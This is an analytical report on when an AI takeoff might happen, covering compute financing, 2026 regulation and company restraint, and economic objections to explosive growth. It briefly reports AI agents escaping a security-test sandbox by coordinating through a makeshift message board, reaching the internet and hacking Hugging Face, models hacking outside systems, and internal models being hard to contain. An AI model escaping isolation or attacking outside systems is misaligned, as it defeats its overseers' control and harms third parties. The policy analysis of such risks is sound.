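Investors fund AI companies based on expected earnings, so a company can spend far more than its current revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion construction programme. Lenders have since committed nearly that much: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

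Anthropic's suppliers made these loans safer. The chip company Broadcom guarantees most of the $34.5 billion, and Google promises to cover part of the losses if the data centres' tenant stops paying rent. Lenders charge 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not guarantee, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the rest, partly because holders of the guaranteed debt also get paid first. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

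That conclusion is convincing for the next year or two, since most of the money is already committed, but less so for a budget ten times as large. Broadcom and Google profit from the AI boom, so a slump would weaken their guarantees just when lenders needed them most. Epoch AI has pointed out that investors also prefer to increase their stakes in steps and check the returns after each one. Compute can grow tenfold a year if each tenfold increase takes a year to build and assess, but only about 2.2-fold a year if larger projects take three years each.

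Capable AI can also pay for its own expansion. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys chips, and chips make better AI. If doubling training compute more than doubled revenue, the loop could sustain an acceleration without better methods. They expect this loop to work more slowly than the one in which AI speeds up AI research. Revenue cannot outgrow the economy forever, so in the long run this reply works only if AI makes the whole economy grow faster.

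The strongest reply is that better software needs no new chips. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute for training grows twelvefold a year. If compute stopped growing, efficiency gains alone would keep progress at a little under half its former speed. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, those gains would also fade, because research would no longer get more compute. But if machines can do the research and a fixed stock of chips is enough for their experiments, progress could speed up just as spending levels off. How much a shortage of money matters therefore depends on whether it comes before or after automated research.

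### The argument that 2030 is a turning point

Todd's forecast in early 2025 centered on the timing. He traced recent progress to larger models, training in reasoning, longer thinking time and better software for agents, all of which depend on a growing supply of compute and researchers. He expected these drivers to last until 2028 and perhaps 2032. He wrote that, at current rates of growth, they would begin to meet bottlenecks around 2030. He concluded that either AI would become capable of triggering an acceleration by about then, or progress would probably slow significantly.

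He illustrated the limits of spending with the cost of a single training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had projected that it would cost about $10 billion to train a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Google, Microsoft and Meta could afford that, since each earned $50 billion to $100 billion a year in profit. A run ten times as large would cost a whole year's profit or more unless computing became cheaper.

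The argument gives a good reason to expect growth in compute to slow around 2030, but its two outcomes are not the only ones possible, as Todd acknowledged. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly, because companies could keep adding chips without raising their budgets, the chips would improve, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had. AI could therefore reach the level needed for a takeoff during a slowdown. It could also reach that level before 2030 without a takeoff following, if the returns to research were too low.

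### Effect on the timeline

Limits on money, chips and electricity hardly affect a forecast that takeoff will start in 2028, but they push later dates back by years. Suppose growth in compute slows at the end of 2030 from fourfold a year to 1.6-fold, which is a third as many doublings a year. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, ability then also grows a third as fast. A level of ability expected at the end of 2032 on the old trend would arrive at the end of 2036, and one expected at the end of 2035 would arrive at the end of 2045.

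A slowdown also means that misjudging how capable an automated researcher must be throws a forecast off by more years. If the necessary time horizon is eight times as long as a forecaster thought, models need three more doublings. These take less than two years at seven months each, but more than five years at a third of that pace. Forecasters who expect takeoff around 2030 should therefore allow for a substantial chance that it comes a decade or more later.

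## Regulation, public opposition and restraint by companies

Even if a company has enough money and chips, a government may forbid its next step, or its own staff may think the next model too dangerous to use. How much such restraint delays a takeoff depends on what it limits. A government can limit the training of models, the use of AI in AI research, or the chips and data centres that both need. It can also control the release of finished models or their use in particular fields, as when a medical regulator requires clinical trials of an AI-designed drug.

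Suppose a company finishes a better model every six months, and a law requires a three-month safety review before public release. The public gets each model three months late, but the company can use it immediately to build the next one, so the delay never grows. If the law required the review before the company's own researchers could use the model, each generation would take nine months, and ten generations would take seven and a half years instead of five. The same review would slow a takeoff by a larger factor. If each generation would otherwise take one month, it would take four with the review.

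### Kurzweil's case that regulation only diverts technology

Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that regulation had not measurably affected the trends he followed, although governments already regulated technology extensively. In the chapter that Alan reprints, his main example is embryonic stem cell research, for which the US government then restricted funding. Californians voted to spend $3 billion on the research, and Harvard set up a large centre. The controversy also pushed scientists towards other methods, such as turning skin cells directly into other kinds of cell. Kurzweil thought economic forces would overcome anything short of a worldwide totalitarian state. In 2020 he compared ethical debates to stones in a stream and said they had not held up any of these technologies "for one week".

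Later research supported his example. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he did the same with human cells. The trends in computing are weaker evidence, because hardly any government had tried to slow them.

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) objected that Kurzweil discussed only whether regulation would slow technology, and never whether governments ought to regulate AI. Kurzweil preferred an open market to secretive government programmes for AI. Yet he had just argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and Hibbard doubted that Kurzweil would have wanted an open market in nuclear weapons.

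### Technologies that governments restrained

Human cloning is the clearest example of restraint holding back a technology. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and dozens of countries then banned cloning children. Thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned child, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method. But few people wanted a cloned child, and a country that allowed cloning would have gained no military or commercial advantage.

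Nuclear power was far more valuable, and it still stalled in the United States. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for about thirty years. Regulation was only one cause, along with high costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. Many cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France, by contrast, built enough reactors in about fifteen years to supply three-quarters of its electricity.

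The history of genetically modified crops only partly supports Kurzweil, because European opposition didn't stop the technology but did keep nearly all of the crops out of European fields. He noted in 2005 that most American crops were already genetically modified, and thought that Europe was beginning to accept them. American farmers kept planting them, but twenty years later European farmers still grew only one commercially, a variety of maize.

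Most restraint in these cases failed for reasons that also apply to AI research. The possible gains are enormous, and a method forbidden in one laboratory can be used in another. But a data centre, like a reactor, is expensive, takes years to build and has neighbours who can object.

### Law and policy in late 2026

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act depend on what people use a system for. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026). The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into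 Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Laws in California and New York and an EU code of practice are more relevant to the self-improvement loop because they cover the developers of the most capable models. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures companies must report.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Newsday. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the new version cut the time for the government's pre-release review of models from 90 days to 30. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order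 on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the order imposes no licensing or permits, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) adds that it does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The administration has since finalized the arrangements for these reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

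On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The monitoring is supposed to cover training as well as deployment, so the accord covers work inside the companies, which the June order does not. But it sets no limit on what they may train or how much research they may automate.

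The accord is also not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That weakens the case for self-policing, though outside auditors and board committees might make such warnings harder to ignore.

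### Bills before Congress

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes earlier calls from industry and government for a pause.

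The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development but unlikely to do it quickly. In late September, the only measure that could plausibly pass before the elections dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft from June would even have loosened some restraints by overriding state AI laws for three years.

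Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a mandatory limit on training before 2029 would need either his consent or many Republican votes. An accident could produce that support. Forecasters who expect takeoff in 2027 or 2028 have good reason to assume that no such law will be in force, but those who expect it in the 2030s do not.

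### International appeals

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement therefore leaves out the two countries that matter most to a takeoff.

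Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). In September, heads of technology companies had urged the UN to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A framework could eventually limit automated research, but so far Guterres has only asked governments to negotiate one.

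### Data centres and public opinion

American voters have done more than Congress to restrain AI companies. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) lists the opponents' reasons as electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These reasons are unrelated to self-improving machines, but blocking a data centre also prevents its use for training AI models.

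Local opposition was already stopping projects before these votes. By spring 2025, the monitoring group Data Center Watch had counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion that they had delayed. These sums are small compared with the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies now invest worldwide, and a company that one county turns away can often build in another.

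Delays to data centres could matter more than cancellations. If opposition made every new data centre a year late, and compute would otherwise quadruple each year, companies would have a quarter of the compute they had planned for any given date. They would reach each level of compute a year later than planned, so a forecast based on compute would slip by about a year. It would slip further only if the delays kept getting longer.

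Opinion polls suggest that opposition will last. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). But *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. Companies may therefore move some construction abroad, as far as chip export rules and power supplies allow.

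The table sorts the measures of late 2026 by where they act.

| Point of action | Measures | Effect on the self-improvement loop |
|---|---|---|
| Training and automated research | White House Accord | Adds voluntary checks but no limits |
| | Sanders–Casar bill (not passed) | Would halt the most advanced work in the United States |
| Chips and data centres | Local votes and cancelled projects | Slow the growth of compute |
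| Release | June executive order, Paris Call | Almost none, since developers can already use the model |
| Use | EU bans and high-risk duties | None directly, though lower sales could leave less money for chips |

### Companies that hold back their own models

Companies can also restrain themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

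In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of leading models. It expects that it would slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In its view, a company that pauses alone just lets another take the lead. A joint pause would need several companies in several countries to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic gives up little by making a promise with these conditions until somebody builds a way to verify a pause, which the company says it will help to do.

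Companies are keeping some models from the public. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

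Holding back a model's release does not stop the model from speeding up research. A company's researchers can use a new model as soon as it works, before any customer has seen it. The chart of engineers' output in Anthropic's June essay marks the date staff got Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture came from a system running a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's November report.

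Withholding a model could speed up the loop for a while. If a company stopped using half its chips to serve customers, it could double the chips available for research. But it would lose revenue that helps pay for the next chips, so it would more likely keep selling older models. Rivals would learn less from a model they could not use, and the public would have less warning of what was coming. A company's decision not to release a model is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has slowed.

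### Whether restraint can hold

Competition gives governments and companies a reason to keep developing AI. The Trump administration's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best models, so a leading developer that paused for a year would soon lose its lead. The lead might last longer if competitors advance partly by copying the leader.

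Anthropic adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the removal of a whole class of missiles under a 1987 treaty, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades of building equipment and trust.

People who think limits on AI could be enforced point to the hardware it needs. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or their memory, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a city. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory and inspect the sites where companies install them. They would also have few companies to watch, whereas a ban on stem-cell research would have had to cover thousands of laboratories.

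Regulators can detect chips more easily than they can determine how the chips are used. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon, and their power use would not reveal the change. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, training that takes a 1,000-megawatt site today would need only about 4 megawatts in five years. Enforcement by counting chips would therefore work best in the next few years, and a lasting limit would have to become stricter over time.

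### Proposals for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose measures for the part of the process that current rules mostly miss. Companies would have to report figures on automation and progress, and tell governments and auditors how they decide to give AI systems a larger role and what goes wrong. Independent experts could evaluate a model before a company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

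They also suggest ways to slow an explosion. A government could let a company continue only if it had adequate safeguards, or limit how much its models' abilities rise within a given period. Officials could arrange in advance with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads while everything else kept running. Some automated research might have to run on networks with no outside connection. The last proposal responds partly to an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to complete security tests in isolation, communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

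A law limiting how quickly AI abilities rise would require a reliable way to measure them. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with the method, and under such a law the company would have a motive to prefer the lowest estimate. Pausing particular workloads would require less measurement, but officials would have to know which workloads were research.

A simpler rule would require people to approve important research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation might keep people in research and development even when AI could do all of it. The work reserved for people would then limit the speed of research, just as tasks that machines cannot do would. But tired reviewers might approve whatever the machines proposed, and the rule would then slow research very little.

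Chan and colleagues acknowledge that delay would postpone benefits such as new medicines, and that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. They still argue that governments must prepare these measures early, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. Events in 2026 support their point about timing. The administration took from 21 May to 2 June just to revise and sign a voluntary order, and Congress had passed no limit on AI development by the end of the year.

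### Effect on the timeline

Most rules in force in late 2026 slow the use of AI or, at most, its release. They may delay a takeoff's effects on the public, but they hardly change when it starts or how fast it goes. Local opposition to data centres can delay the start, probably by a few months to two years unless it spreads much further.

Binding limits on compute or automated research would slow takeoff itself. A permanent, well-enforced ban on superintelligence would limit how capable AI could become, and a worldwide ban of this kind would prevent a singularity for as long as it lasted. A national ban would do much less if another country could continue development.

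A pause in AI training delays a takeoff but can make it faster once it starts. If governments stopped advanced AI training for two years while the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would resume with about six times as many chips. A pause that also covered chip production would avoid most of this effect, but many more companies and countries would have to agree to it.

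## From capable machines to faster economic growth

The last claim in a singularity forecast is that the world would change quickly once machines surpassed people at every kind of intellectual work. This could be false even if machines become that capable. Economists usually study the claim by asking how fast total output would grow, since output includes houses, meals and medical care as well as software.

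### What explosive growth means

Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. That growth made Americans about 20 times as rich. At 30 per cent a year, the same gain would take about 11 years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | US output per person since the 1870s |
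| 2.8% | 25 years | The world economy today |
| 10% | 7 years | China in its three fastest decades |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's mark for a slow takeoff |
| 30% | 2.6 years | A common threshold for explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's mark for a fast takeoff |

The 30 per cent threshold comes from a 2021 study by Tom Davidson. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he gave a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach that threshold by 2100.

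Economists also call growth explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising, even if it starts low. An economy that grew by 2 per cent, then 2.1 per cent, then 2.2 per cent would qualify, though few people would notice for years.

### Two feedback loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses "explosive" in this wider sense. The researchers start from the problem that ideas get harder to find, and ask what could outweigh it once machines do research. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

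Several feedback loops can sustain growth together even if each would die out alone. Suppose that doubling the research done by AI eventually brings 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency. With that loop alone, the gains would shrink each round. But suppose the same research also brings 0.2 of a doubling in chip speed, and the extra output pays for 0.2 of a doubling in the number of chips. The amount of research AI can do depends on the product of all three, so the doublings add up to 1.1 and each round is larger than the one before.

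World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that growth explodes under a similar condition, when every dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 per cent automated, the model reached a mathematical singularity within six years. Those six years begin when software research is fully automated, which has not happened yet. The trends also come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips, which may make software research look more productive than it is.

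5 per cent automation outside software could have a surprisingly large effect, depending on how well the things machines produce can replace everything else.

### Growth limited by what improves slowly

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The paper's main argument against an explosion builds on an observation by the economist William Baumol in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Mozart's day, so concerts become relatively expensive as other work becomes more productive. Activities that improve quickly get cheaper and shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of those that improve slowly grows, so growth comes to depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

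Farming is a good example. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were farmers. Today fewer than 2 per cent are, and they feed a population more than four times as large. Farming has become so productive that it accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, and doubling its productivity again would add little to growth.

The same thing could happen to work done by AI. Suppose machines make one part of the economy's output a million times more plentiful, so that it is nearly free, while the rest stays the same. The table shows how much total output rises for two values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the cheap output can replace the rest.

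| Part of the economy that becomes nearly free | Total output if σ = 0.5 | Total output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software in the US) | 1.02 times | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 1.05 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 250,000 times |

With σ at 0.5, free software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer, or about 4 per cent if the people who now produce it moved to other work. Large gains come only when machines can do nearly everything, because the remaining human tasks limit output, just as they limit progress in AI research. With σ at 1, a small automated sector can speed up growth across the whole economy.

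Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that automation can continue for centuries without raising the growth rate. If machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the newly automated tasks add to growth, but the older ones matter less as they get cheaper, and the two effects can cancel. This may be why two centuries of mechanization did not produce explosive growth. In other versions of their model, full automation makes growth accelerate without limit, and in some of these, output becomes infinite in finite time.

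In his 2026 essay, Jones calls the slow steps "weak links". People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run. He considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones expects AI itself to keep improving very rapidly in the meantime.

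Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) finds that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. The main gain from automating a task is therefore that productivity at that task starts to grow faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarizes their estimate that automation accounts for about half of past growth. Their projections for AI are modest. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they suggest that AI will make output 4 per cent higher by 2040, adding about 0.3 percentage points to growth each year, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

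Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data since the 1950s. For most of that time, automating a task meant inventing, building and installing a machine for it. But a single AI model can take over thousands of office tasks, and its developer can deliver an improved version to every customer overnight. If AI automates work much faster than earlier machines did, their projections are too low. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Both sides therefore accept that bottlenecks exist and disagree mainly about how quickly machines will remove them.

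### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, searched economic data for signs of explosive growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in revised form in 2021. He reasoned that rapid progress in computing could speed up growth across the whole economy only if computing could easily replace other inputs and products. If it could, people would spend a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper. Productivity would grow ever faster, the owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up more of the capital stock.

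Most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth, for example, was not accelerating. A few trends, including the share of income going to capital, pointed towards a singularity, but at their current pace they would take about a century to reach the necessary level. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

More recent spending data support a similar conclusion. Information technology has made up roughly 3 to 4.5 per cent of the American economy since 1985, even though the price of computing has collapsed. The boom in data centres is better evidence for an approaching singularity, because it raises computers' share of the capital stock. But the boom reflects what investors expect AI to earn, and it won't be strong evidence until Nordhaus's other signs also appear.

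The tests can give early warning of a singularity that builds up over decades, as one driven by steadily cheaper computing would. But if the economy accelerates only after machines can do nearly all work, the data could look ordinary until shortly before that point.

### How long adoption takes

Economists' models are mostly about which tasks machines can do. Another objection is that people and organisations take a long time to adopt a machine even when it works. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast this transformation happens.

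Electricity is the classic example. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

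Adoption can be even slower where mistakes can kill people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in such fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a program that the health software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

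Software companies have adopted AI much faster. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI already writes nearly all the code at many of them, yet they release new software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects other office work to follow the same course, with machines doing whatever tasks people can specify and leaving people the essential but ill-defined work in between.

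Surveys of firms have found small effects so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives may not be able to measure such effects well, and their answers are about older and weaker models than those of late 2026.

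The survey also doesn't show whether slow firms or inadequate machines caused the delay. Patel accepts that current models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. If he is right, part of the delay would disappear as soon as developers solved that problem, but tasks such as rewriting contracts, retraining staff and deciding who is liable for errors would still take time.

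### Trials and buildings

Some delays are physical. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so a machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the 11 months before American regulators authorized the vaccine in December.

Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, so the same case shows that people can shorten a bottleneck when they want to. Companies ran stages of the work in parallel, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about drug trials. They agree with critics that trials would hold back AI-designed medicines, but think it is wrong to end the discussion there, because computer simulation and regulatory reform might make testing faster.

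Construction is another slow sector. Builders normally judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and many steps in a large project must be done in sequence. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated in 2023 that the average American construction worker produced about 40 per cent less in 2020 than in 1970, although architects and engineers had started using computers in that period. Better design tools have evidently not been enough to make building faster. A growing economy needs factories, power stations and houses, so slow construction could limit growth for a long time.

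### Machines that do the adapting

People who expect rapid change reply that in all these examples, humans had to do the adapting. Factory owners needed decades to learn how to use electric motors. A superhuman AI could redesign a factory in a day, train its staff, write the software to connect it to suppliers and then run it. New companies built around AI could also take customers from firms that were slow to change.

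This reply is convincing for work that consists of thinking and communicating, but physical work would also require many robots. There are about five million industrial robots today. If robots and automated factories could double that number every year, there would be about five billion after ten years, more than the world's human workforce. Even at that rate, which is far faster than current growth, the physical economy would change about a decade after machines became capable enough to run it.

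Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress on its own. It gives about 65 per cent to the loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80 per cent to the loop in which AI helps to produce more of them. Forethought therefore considers the two chip loops more likely to work, but both must wait for factories. An acceleration that began in software and faded could resume years later, once AI had expanded the supply of chips.

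Machines would also need people's permission to do the work. Narayanan thinks that people who check AI's work slow it down but are essential to keeping control, and many governments, professions and customers will probably agree. A superhuman AI might persuade them otherwise, but nobody can assume it would. Where people have the power to insist on human doctors, judges or managers, that preference will slow growth.

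### Whether an explosion matters

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion.

One reason to share his doubt is that steady progress can produce the same result a few years later. The economic objections also support his doubt. Suppose takeoff starts in 2030 and the economy needs 20 years after takeoff ends to absorb superhuman AI. A one-year takeoff would lead to a transformed economy in 2051. A ten-year takeoff would delay that by nine years, to 2060, or by less if firms began adapting to the weaker systems along the way.

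The speed of a takeoff matters more for AI's dangers than for its effect on growth. Jones warns that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even while they delay its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link. Someone could use AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory before hospitals have reorganized to use it. A one-year takeoff would leave defenders much less time to prepare than a ten-year one, whether or not economic growth had changed.

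### Effect on the timeline

Slow adoption and weak links in the economy delay the transformation of the world, not the arrival of superhuman AI. Someone could agree with Patel about superintelligence by 2030 and still expect ordinary economic growth in 2035, because he is forecasting what machines will be able to do. The objections affect the start of takeoff only indirectly, since slow adoption leaves AI companies with less money for chips.

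How long the economy would lag behind AI is uncertain, but a decade or two seems plausible because building factories and robots and changing organisations takes time. If superhuman AI arrives around 2030, a lag lasting beyond 2100 is much harder to believe. Essential work would have to stay slow for 70 years despite better engineers than any alive today, either because of physical limits they could not overcome or because people chose to keep doing the work themselves.
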